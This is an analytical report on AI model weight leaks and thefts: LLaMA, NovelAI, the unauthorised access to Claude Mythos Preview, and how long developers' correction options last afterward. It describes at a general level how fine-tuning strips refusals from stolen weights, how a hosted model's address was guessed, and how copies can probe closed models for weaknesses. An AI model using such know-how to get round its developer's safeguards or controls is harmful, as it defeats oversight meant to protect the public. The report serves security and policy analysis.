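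The most conspicuous misuse in the first weeks was a chatbot on the chat service Discord. Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot* describes users asking it to rank people's ethnicities, among other things, and the bot producing racist abuse. Vice presented this as a result of the leak, but according to DeepLearning.AI, Alfredo Ortega, the software engineer who built the bot, maintained that he had downloaded the model legitimately. If he was right, the bot would have existed without the leak, and Meta's difficulty was that it had shared the files outside the company.

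The senators mentioned one other use of LLaMA itself, by people who generated profiles and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They thought it "easy to imagine" that spammers and cybercriminals would adopt the model, but gave no case of this. Their examples of more serious abuse involved other systems, including fake pornography made with the image generator Stable Diffusion and malware written with ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT was a hosted service with filters, the malware example shows that control of the weights does not prevent all misuse.

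Others doubted that much harm would follow. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that there seemed to be no documented cases of the predicted wave of malicious use. Their narrow definition of malicious use excluded students who cheat and websites full of machine-written spam. The Verge published the remark within a week of the leak, which was far too early to judge the leak's effects.

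In June Vipul Ved Prakash told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways of writing messages than LLaMA. He had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, but he also ran a company that was building open models on a copy of LLaMA's training recipe. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. He thought LLaMA could be used for disinformation or spam but pointed out that it was smaller and less capable than the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Comparable open models also existed by then, which may limit how much the leak added.

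The evidence of benefit is also thin. The leak gave hobbyists and small developers a model that Meta had reserved for institutions. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped to distribute the files, called the ability to run LLaMA on one A100 a "huge leap", and people soon adapted it to run on ordinary computers. But Meta had already been offering the model to academics, and Alpaca came from a university that qualified for access, so it is hard to credit the leak with the research that followed. The reports from 2023 contain demonstrations and opinions on both sides, but none measures how much fraud or useful work would not have happened without the leak.

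Biderman told The Verge she was worried that leaks would make the relationship between researchers and the public more adversarial and make it harder for people to release things. Meta, at least, released its later models more openly.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 the two leading members of a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses and that closed ones may strengthen a few large companies. But they complained that Meta should have expected the leak. It had distributed a powerful model with what they called "seemingly minimal protections", and they found little sign that it had assessed the danger beforehand.

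They also argued that, at that stage of the technology, a company could update and control a centralised model more effectively in response to abuse, whereas a model like LLaMA would always be available to criminals once it was out. Several of their questions follow from this, including how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it was tracking what people did with LLaMA, and which takedown notices it had sent. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or in a sandbox that it ran.

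An API would have kept Meta's correction options intact, but researchers would have lost the freedom to inspect and retrain the model, which was much of the reason for the release. A sandbox might have preserved some of that freedom, depending on what Meta allowed, but it would have cost Meta money and made the company a gatekeeper for research on its own product.

Zuckerberg declined VentureBeat's request for comment on the letter. At a company meeting that week, he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, which was consistent with what the company had been telling reporters since March. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices because of the leak. A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use.

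Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, reported that it was free for research and commercial use. Users had to accept a policy on what they could do with it, but Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) noted that Meta might struggle to enforce such rules once the model was out. Meta had in effect stopped vetting users but kept the rules on use, although, as in March, it could not see what users did on private machines.

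Meta openly released a newer model 137 days after the torrent appeared. Until then, the leak gave unapproved people a Meta model they could not otherwise have had. Afterward they could lawfully download the newer one, so it is nearly impossible to separate the later effects of the leak from those of Meta's own decision. The release also makes LLaMA a poor guide to how a company would behave if it badly wanted its weights back. Meta sent takedown notices, but it cannot have regarded public access to such a model as a disaster, since it released one itself that summer.

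### NovelAI and the problem of mixed models

Anlatan owns NovelAI, a commercial service that generates text and images. It ran NovelAI's image models for customers through its own website, so it had more correction options to lose than Meta did. By November 2022, at least one of those models was circulating without permission.

In a notice that GitHub published on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked the site to remove a repository that linked to leaked copies of Anlatan's software, along with 23 forks. The repository also contained code from the system that Anlatan used to run its service, so part of the software around the model had leaked along with the weights. Someone with a copy of the weights can use this code to run the model more easily and leave out any parts of it they do not want.

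Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had found the same user distributing its model and code. The main repository and most of the forks had "4chan" and "lowvram" in their names. "Lowvram" suggests a version for graphics cards with little memory, which would be the same move towards cheap hardware that LLaMA's users made a few months later. Anlatan was also pursuing copies on Hugging Face, whose public list of legal demands, *takedown-notices*, includes one from NovelAI dated 22 November.

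Even the maker of a model may not know whether it contains leaked weights, and takedowns cannot solve this problem. Makers of image models often merge two or more of them by combining their weights, and the new model has some of the traits of each. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a conversation on Hugging Face, a user who wanted to avoid building on the leaked NovelAI weights by accident asked the maker of one such model whether it contained them. The maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have come in through a merge. They could not be sure because they had forgotten which models they had used.

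The maker seems to have been willing to fix this. They planned to build the next version only from models that had not leaked, but they did not want to rebuild the current one yet because it would be expensive. Even this cooperative person could not tell whether a recall applied to them. This is one anecdote about an image model, but the same could happen with language models, because people can merge those too and forget what went into them.

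NovelAI later published some of its early weights itself. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, the company stopped offering one of its first anime models on its service and released the weights under a licence that bars commercial use. It also published a fuller version, which it calls its oldest anime model, for research and personal use. This had happened by September 2024, when a user proposed a small correction to the model's page. These may or may not be the files that leaked in 2022. If they are, NovelAI spent part of November 2022 trying to remove weights that it published less than two years later.

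Meta and Anlatan both relied on copyright, and both later published models of the kind they had tried to remove. Their reasons for objecting were largely commercial or reputational, and such reasons can fade as better models replace the leaked one. But if a developer withholds a model because it can attack computer systems, that ability may still be harmful when the model is no longer worth selling.

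### Claude Mythos Preview: unauthorised use without stolen weights

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could be used to attack computer systems. In testing, it had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and had written working programs to exploit them, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic gave access, for defensive work only, to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to about 40 further organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a model with similar abilities. The benefit of this staged rollout depended entirely on keeping everyone else out of the first stage.

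A handful of unauthorized users got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, relied on a person familiar with the matter and on documents its reporters had seen. The group met in a private online forum about unreleased AI models, and it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One person involved worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group knew the pattern from data that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training.

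Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access reached beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. The group described its motive as curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that it had not used the model for cyberattacks.

From the reported facts, this was unauthorised use of a hosted model, although Fortune's headline called it a leak. The group could send requests to Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not have its weights. Anthropic could therefore have ended the access without the group's consent, for instance by changing the address, cancelling the group's credentials or suspending the vendor. Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA in any of these ways after the weights leaked on 3 March 2023.

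It is less clear whether, or when, Anthropic cut the group off. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the group still had access, two weeks after it started using the model. Fortune repeated this on 23 April and reported no change.

Fourteen days is a long time for a model meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's statement refers to investigating a report, which suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the group from journalists and not from its own logs. If so, Anthropic could have revoked access but did not know it needed to. Misuse through a vendor can be harder to notice because requests from a partner's environment may look like the partner's own work.

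David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that something like this "was bound to happen". He also claimed that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for the claim about China, and the group's method provides none, because guessing an address only lets a person use a model. Copying the weights would require access to the systems where Anthropic stores them. His first point is better founded, because each additional organisation in a restricted release adds people and systems that could let an outsider in, and Anthropic had admitted about 50 at the start.

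### The cases compared

| Case | What escaped | Who held it | Options that still worked | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights of four models | Approved researchers, then anyone who downloaded the torrent | Takedown requests to websites, and licence terms for people who chose to respect them | Vetting lasted 7 days from the announcement. Takedowns worked on named sites but not on saved copies |
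| Alpaca, 2023 | Use of an online chatbot | Stanford, which at first held back the weights | Shutdown of the chatbot | As long as Stanford alone held Alpaca's weights |
| NovelAI, 2022 | An image model and part of the code for running it | Users of GitHub and other sites, and makers of merged models | Takedown requests, and changes to the official service | Anlatan caught the same user distributing its files twice by 30 November |
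| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model, with no reported loss of weights | Anthropic and its partners, while a small group had unauthorised use | Revocation, new filters and replacement of the model, all without the group's consent | As long as Anthropic keeps the weights. The group's use lasted at least 14 days |

Four cases are too few to estimate how often weights are stolen or leaked or how much damage follows, and they are not a fair sample. The LLaMA and NovelAI leaks are known because people posted the files publicly, and the Mythos case is known because the group talked to a reporter. A spy service that copied a company's weights would do neither, so any such theft would be missing from the table. Thefts by the most capable thieves are the most likely to go unnoticed.

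The models that leaked were also fairly harmless. LLaMA was weaker than the best commercial models of its day, and NovelAI's model made pictures. Neither leak led to a known catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody stole a model that can find and exploit thousands of software flaws. Mythos Preview is such a model, but its weights apparently weren't leaked or stolen. None of these cases combines a dangerous model with the loss of its weights, so anyone judging that combination has to reason from cases that involved only one of the two.

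## Which correction options last longer after a theft, and how fast do they decay?

The developer's filters, counters and updates don't affect a copy that someone else can run, but other obstacles remain for a while. The model still refuses some requests, and the copy-holder still needs suitable hardware. Websites and courts may still act, and people the model could harm may have time to protect themselves. These obstacles slow the copy-holder down but don't restore the developer's power to change the copy, and how much they help depends on how long each one lasts.

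Nobody appears to have measured how long correction options last after a real theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the models in the known leaks were much weaker than today's. The order and time scales in this table are therefore estimates.

| What remains | Likely duration | What wears it down | What someone could measure | Measured rate |
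|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour trained into the weights | Days, once a skilled copy-holder sets to work | Further training, deliberate or careless | Share of dangerous requests that altered copies still refuse | Laboratory experiments only |
| Removal from hosting sites | Days to weeks after publication | Saved files, torrents, altered versions | Public copies still online, day by day | None |
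| Time to repair weaknesses | Weeks to months | Attackers who act before defenders install repairs | Share of systems repaired before the first attack | Ordinary software flaws only |
| Need for computing hardware | No time for a rich copy-holder, years for a poor one | Rental, compression, newer chips | Lowest hourly cost of running the copy | Rental prices, but no series for one frontier-sized model |
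| Legal pursuit | Years, though often weak from the start | Borders, anonymity, lost evidence | Share of copy-holders whom courts or police stop | None |

### Safety behaviour trained into the weights

Toh and Jain cite a growing number of experiments in which people who had a model's weights cheaply removed its safety training by fine-tuning. How long the model's refusals last therefore depends mostly on how soon someone with a copy and the necessary skill wants to remove them.

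After a secret theft, the person who alters the model may be the thief. After a public leak, it could be anyone who downloaded the files. Tse and colleagues point out that the others do not have to repeat the work. A professional team can publish an altered version for ordinary users to download and run. Because one capable and willing person can do the work for everyone, the average skill of the people with copies hardly matters.

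People who hold a copy of the model can also weaken its safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that further training on common, harmless data can do this, so a company that adapted a leaked model to its own business might make it less safe without noticing. They also report that the larger a model is, the more its dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed. LLaMA refused few requests to begin with, so its leak is a poor guide to what would happen with a frontier model.

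Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much effort it takes to remove a model's refusals, but not of how soon someone with a stolen copy would do it. Tse and colleagues also warn that the usual durability tests can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable safeguards are. Developers are working on models that resist such changes, but a company whose weights have just been stolen would be unwise to rely on the refusals for long.

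The copy may help someone attack the developer's own service. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because the provider monitors their use. A thief with an exact copy of the hosted model would presumably find this even easier. The developer can still repair the hosted version if it learns of the weakness.

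### Removal from hosting sites

If a thief keeps the weights secret, there are no public copies to take down. Once someone publishes them, removal requests work on named sites but almost nowhere else, as Meta found with LLaMA. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b by torrent. Mistral chose to release its model, but a thief could publish stolen weights the same way.

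Takedowns still help, because people have to find a file before they can download it. In a comment that NTIA quotes, GitHub argued that most material posted online stays obscure and spreads widely only if platforms help people discover and share it. GitHub runs such a platform and was arguing against restrictions on open weights, but the point is fair for most files. It applies less to a stolen frontier model, because the theft would be in the news and people would go looking for the weights.

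Larger files spread a little more slowly. The largest LLaMA model took up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in about three hours. A one-terabyte file (1,000 gigabytes) takes about 22 hours on the same connection and will not fit on many laptops. The delay might give a developer's lawyers slightly more time to respond than Meta's had.

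Altered copies are harder to find. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and for marking weights so that their owner can recognise a modified copy. A determined person can defeat both. A daily count of public copies after a leak would show how fast takedowns lose their effect. For LLaMA, the public record has only a single count of repositories from GitHub and no comparable figure for the torrents.

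### The time defenders have to repair weaknesses

If a stolen model can find flaws in software, the people who run that software need to fix them before someone with a copy attacks. An earlier theft, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), shows how such a race can go. A group known as the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA tools including EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

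The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, infers much the same from the dates. Microsoft cancelled its regular patches for February 2017 and fixed the flaw in March, when the Shadow Brokers had so far published only screenshots of file names.

Microsoft released the patch on 14 March, and the Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit on 14 April. On 12 May, criminals launched WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Windows users had had 59 days to install the patch, but according to Virus Bulletin (2018), WannaCry still infected more than 230,000 computers.

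A patch protects only the machines where it is installed. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) notes that many users were unable to update their systems. A hospital, for example, may have to test a patch with its medical equipment first, or may depend on a version of Windows too old to receive one.

Other users had little reason to hurry. On the day of the leak, Ullrich (2017) pointed out in *ETERNALBLUE*, a note for security staff, that Microsoft's March bulletin had listed all the flaws as "not used in exploits". The security centre that published the note kept its public alert level at green because a patch was available. That level was reasonable for anyone who had installed the patch, but a great many people had not.

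The leaked tools did harm before WannaCry. According to Check Point Research, one of them had already infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries. International Business Times, citing the security company Proofpoint, reports that criminals were using EternalBlue itself as early as April to mine the cryptocurrency Monero on other people's computers. The window between the leak and that first known use was at most 16 days.

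Attackers have become faster since then. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security business Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) estimates that attackers first exploited a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch came out. The average leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, and a few very early attacks can pull it down, so it does not mean that most patches come too late. But defenders can no longer expect the month's head start that Windows users had in 2017.

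Most differences between EternalBlue and a general-purpose model favour an attacker who has the model. The March patch protected a machine from EternalBlue permanently, but a model that can search for flaws may find another after each repair. The NSA could also tell Microsoft exactly what to fix, while a developer whose model was stolen would not know which flaws the copy would find. The developer could run its own copy and report the results to software makers, which was the purpose of the restricted release of Mythos Preview. However, two copies may not find the same flaws if their users give them different tasks and different amounts of computing power.

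Software updates can't counter some of a model's abilities, such as making a fraudster more persuasive, and preparing for a new biological weapon could take years. The dates from 2017 may be too pessimistic in one respect, because EternalBlue was a small program that an attacker could run on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs far more computing power.

### The need for computing hardware

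Suppose that a thief has a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte (8 bits) each. The file takes up about 1 TB, all of which has to fit in the processors' memory. A DGX H100, a server that Nvidia sells for AI work, has eight processors with 80 GB each:

- one server: 8 × 80 GB = 640 GB
- two servers: 2 × 640 GB = 1,280 GB

One server is too small, but two can hold the weights and leave 280 GB for working memory, which stores intermediate results for the text the model is processing. Longer texts and more simultaneous requests need more working memory, so even two servers may not be enough for heavy use.

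Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about this size. vLLM is a free program that runs models, and its *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* lists 16 H800 processors as the minimum for running the one-byte version with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The H800 is a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market and also has 80 GB, so this is again two servers. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token, according to LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). This saves much computation but no memory, because the next token may need different weights.

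Two servers are enough for a small group. In one of vLLM's tests, on 16 of Nvidia's newer H200 processors, Kimi K2 handled 16 requests at once and produced about 339 tokens a second in total. A company with a million users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day would have to produce ten billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second. At the speed of that test, it would need about 340 sets of 16 processors, or some 5,500 in total. A commercial service could manage with fewer by processing hundreds of requests together, but it would also need spare capacity for busy hours, and it would still need far more than two servers.

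Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses this gap to argue that stolen weights could become less valuable. He considers a future in which models gain new abilities mainly by computing for longer on each task. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for that computing, which would cost much more than training if the thief used the model on anything like the scale of the leading companies. This is a good argument about a rival company with millions of customers, but a weaker one about a thief with one hard problem. As Ord notes, users can use a thousand times the normal amount of computing on a difficult task and very little on easy ones, so a small group could put its whole budget into finding one valuable flaw.

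The hardware barrier stops hobbyists and poorly funded criminals from running a model of this size, and it stops many richer thieves from offering it to the general public. It does not stop a state, a large company or a criminal group that can spend tens of thousands of dollars a month. It also applies only to whoever runs the model, so a group with two servers could sell access to customers who own only a laptop.

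Renting servers instead of buying them lowers the barrier for the copy-holder. The cloud company Nebius set its on-demand price for an H100 at $4.50 an hour from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, 16 H100s cost $72 an hour, or about $52,000 for 30 days, which is less than a thousandth of the $78 million OpenAI reportedly spent training GPT-4.

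Unless the thief already owns a data centre, they also have to find processors to rent, which has become harder this year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of processor. In September a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a three-month rental and found no supplier, although Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* recorded a highest going rate of only 87,000 yuan. Rents rose during 2026 by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

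Smaller versions also weaken the barrier. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up 500 GB and fits into one of the 640 GB servers. Real files are a bit larger. *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, lists a compressed trillion-weight model at 591 GB, presumably because some parts keep a higher precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* puts a 4-bit model on eight H200s, half the number that vLLM used in its test of the one-byte Kimi K2. On the Nvidia forum, enthusiasts discuss spreading such models across clusters of small desktop machines, but one asks for help because a later Kimi model will not run on eight devices, so this evidently still takes skill as well as enough memory.

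Newer chips have the same effect as compression. The chipmaker AMD ran Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.56 TB, on eight of its own processors (AMD, 2026). Developers tend to use up such gains by building larger models, but a stolen file stays the same size, so each generation of chips makes it easier to run. It might still be years before a laptop can run a trillion-weight model, and openly published models may have overtaken it by then.

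### Legal pursuit

Legal pursuit probably lasts longest, because a court order or criminal charge can remain in force long after the files have spread. But it is weak from the start against someone who can't be identified or who lives where the courts won't cooperate. Even the terms of an open licence can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited such use.

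Legal measures work better when whoever holds the copy needs a company's help to run it. NTIA observes that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests and other legal measures more effective against those models. If a thief rents 16 processors, a takedown request can go to the supplier, but the supplier would still have to find out what the customer was running.

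This advantage depends on the hardware barrier. When compression or a new chip lets the thief run the model on a machine at home, the developer loses both the barrier and the supplier it could have served with a court order. Legal pursuit and the need for hardware are therefore less independent than they look.

Bengio and colleagues write that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely. That is largely true of a criminal gang, but a thief who wants to sell to established businesses needs buyers who do face those pressures. A bank or a software company would probably be at least as careful with a stolen model as Stanford was with Alpaca. So the law may keep the model out of respectable products for years but do little to stop the people most likely to misuse it.

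To win a case, the developer also needs evidence that a particular system came from its weights. Watermarks in a model's output can help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that they make misuse less anonymous but cannot prevent it, and concedes that skilled attackers often get round them. Evidence of the break-in may disappear sooner. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping security logs, and after that a company may have no record of how the intruder got in.

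### How late discovery uses up the time

Someone with a copy of the weights can start work the day they are copied, but defenders can't start until someone warns them. A public leak is usually easy to notice, but if the thief keeps quiet, the developer may lose weeks or months before responding.

Security companies measure dwell time, the period between an intruder's arrival in a network and the discovery of the intrusion. In the incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Kutscher. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained remote IT jobs. Mandiant links the overall rise to intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in network edge devices that ordinary security software does not monitor.

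The 14-day figure is probably too optimistic for weight theft because it includes ransomware attacks, in which the attackers reveal themselves to demand money. Someone who wants to use a stolen model in secret has reason to stay hidden, as a spy would, so 122 days is a better guide, though still a rough one. An intruder may spend weeks in a network before reaching the weights, which would make the delay between copying and discovery shorter than the dwell time. But the figures also exclude intrusions that nobody has found.

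A delay of 14 days would use up half of the 28 days between the EternalBlue leak and WannaCry. A delay of 122 days could give a thief time to train away the model's refusals and use two rented servers for three months before the developer warned anyone. If the company kept its logs for 90 days, the entries from the day of the break-in would by then have been gone for about a month.

Companies are getting somewhat better at noticing intrusions. They found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the other 48% they presumably heard from someone else, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos Preview. But companies have less time to act on a small warning. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another, and the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises companies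 to treat routine alerts as signs of a more serious intrusion to come, and to keep their logs for much longer than 90 days.

The longest delays he reports involve BRICKSTORM, a program that intruders install on network devices to keep a way back in. It has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. A developer that found it but had only 90 days of logs might be unable to tell whether the weights had been copied. It would then have to choose between warning software makers about a theft that might not have happened and leaving them unprepared while it investigated.

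## How would a secret theft by a state differ from a public leak?

Meta knew within days that strangers had LLaMA, because anyone could see the files online. A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep the theft secret. Only one government would then have the model, so fewer people could misuse it than if anyone could download it. But that government might have its own data centres and expert staff, and the developer might go on filtering, updating and withholding its model, believing that no one else had a copy.

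### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

How exposed a company is depends on who wants its weights. In a 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the security that would stop each class. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four others had formerly worked at such companies. The rest specialised in national security, industry security or insider threats.

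The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, break-ins, compromised suppliers, and the bribery or blackmail of employees. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with secure software can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

The experts scored how feasible each attack vector would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic protection. They judged eight of the 38 infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the strongest two, which consist mainly of states. A company that prepares only for criminals would probably overlook those eight.

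Each class of attacker has a matching security level (SL):

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make an opportunistic or low-priority attempt | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | 2 |
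| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

The layers have to be independent to avoid common-mode failure. Eight layers add little to one if the same administrator can switch them all off. Even SL5 is not a guarantee, because RAND defines it as a level at which a system could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

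These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about states. Some thought the measures for SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scores also describe a single attempt, and a state can try many times. RAND assumed the size of frontier models would make copying easier to notice or prevent, but research such as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) casts doubt on how much file size protects weights.

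### The draft standard for SL5

A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, which includes security engineers from leading AI companies, is trying to turn the top security level, SL5, into something a company could build. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years to spend, a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

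Under the draft, a company would develop and train its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the computers that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, and would run only code the company had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep a copy of the weights from leaving even if every other defence failed. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone, and critical operations would need approval from two people.

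This would be expensive and inconvenient. Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may no longer be able to train one model across several distant data centres, because they would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Today's commercial AI chips also lack some of the protection the draft requires. They have not settled whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state.

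The isolated network is for development, training and internal use. A company could not serve the public from a network with no outside connection, and in a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed whether a model could still answer requests at all under SL5 as an open problem. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, whose best models would be useful mostly inside the company. Filters, rollbacks and account closures matter most for models the public uses every day, and those models would be harder to protect at SL5.

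The US government has begun work on a less ambitious scheme. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that is voluntary for private companies. The guidance covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, supply chain and personnel to a related project.

### How secure are the leading companies now?

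According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three. The newspaper called their systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. Dobler's *Anthropic und OpenAI* (2026) relays the same report, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. The finding is hard to check because EconoTimes does not name the reviewers or describe their tests.

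*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy of the time, which said its ASL-3 Security Standard should leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The newsletter ailabwatch points out that the standard excludes state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic. Anthropic also wrote that it expected to need a higher standard to protect against theft by states.

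In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well behind. This was a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their levels. If both assessments are right, the two companies moved up by at most one level in 19 months, although the reviewers may have applied the scale more strictly than Thiergart did.

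Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies might spend too little on security because each bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model, and because a company that spends heavily while its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. Nevo wrote that the United States was years from being able to protect these systems against hostile states, and proposed secure government-owned data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that companies have begun to act on their own by recruiting former intelligence staff. These recruits know how spies work, but they can't make up for missing chips and buildings.

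Attackers are improving too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked models to take control of part of a simulated company's network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended, so the result does not show that a cheap model can break into a well-defended AI company. But a thief with stolen weights would also be using a model without the developer's safeguards, and might use it to attack another company.

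### Convictions, charges and claims

The best evidence of spying at AI companies is a court conviction. In January 2026, a former Google software engineer was found guilty of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint. Thiergart had earlier described what appears to be the same case, in which an engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. The conviction shows that an insider can take valuable material from a company with a strong reputation for security, although the reports describe stolen documents rather than model weights.

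The case against an OpenAI engineer proves much less. Prosecutors charged him in October 2026 with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. His lawyer notes that the charge concerns only a federal recording law, not trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. OpenAI dismissed him. The company currently has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which relays a Vox article.

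In other reported break-ins, the intruders also did not reach the weights. attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned about its technology. Lebanon24 reports that the founders of a start-up called Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours. The same report cites Joshua Saxe, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that such messages can reveal how a company trains its models. That knowledge might later help a thief run or retrain stolen weights.

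Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, has written letters expressing concern about the theft of model weights, but the letters are not evidence that a theft took place.

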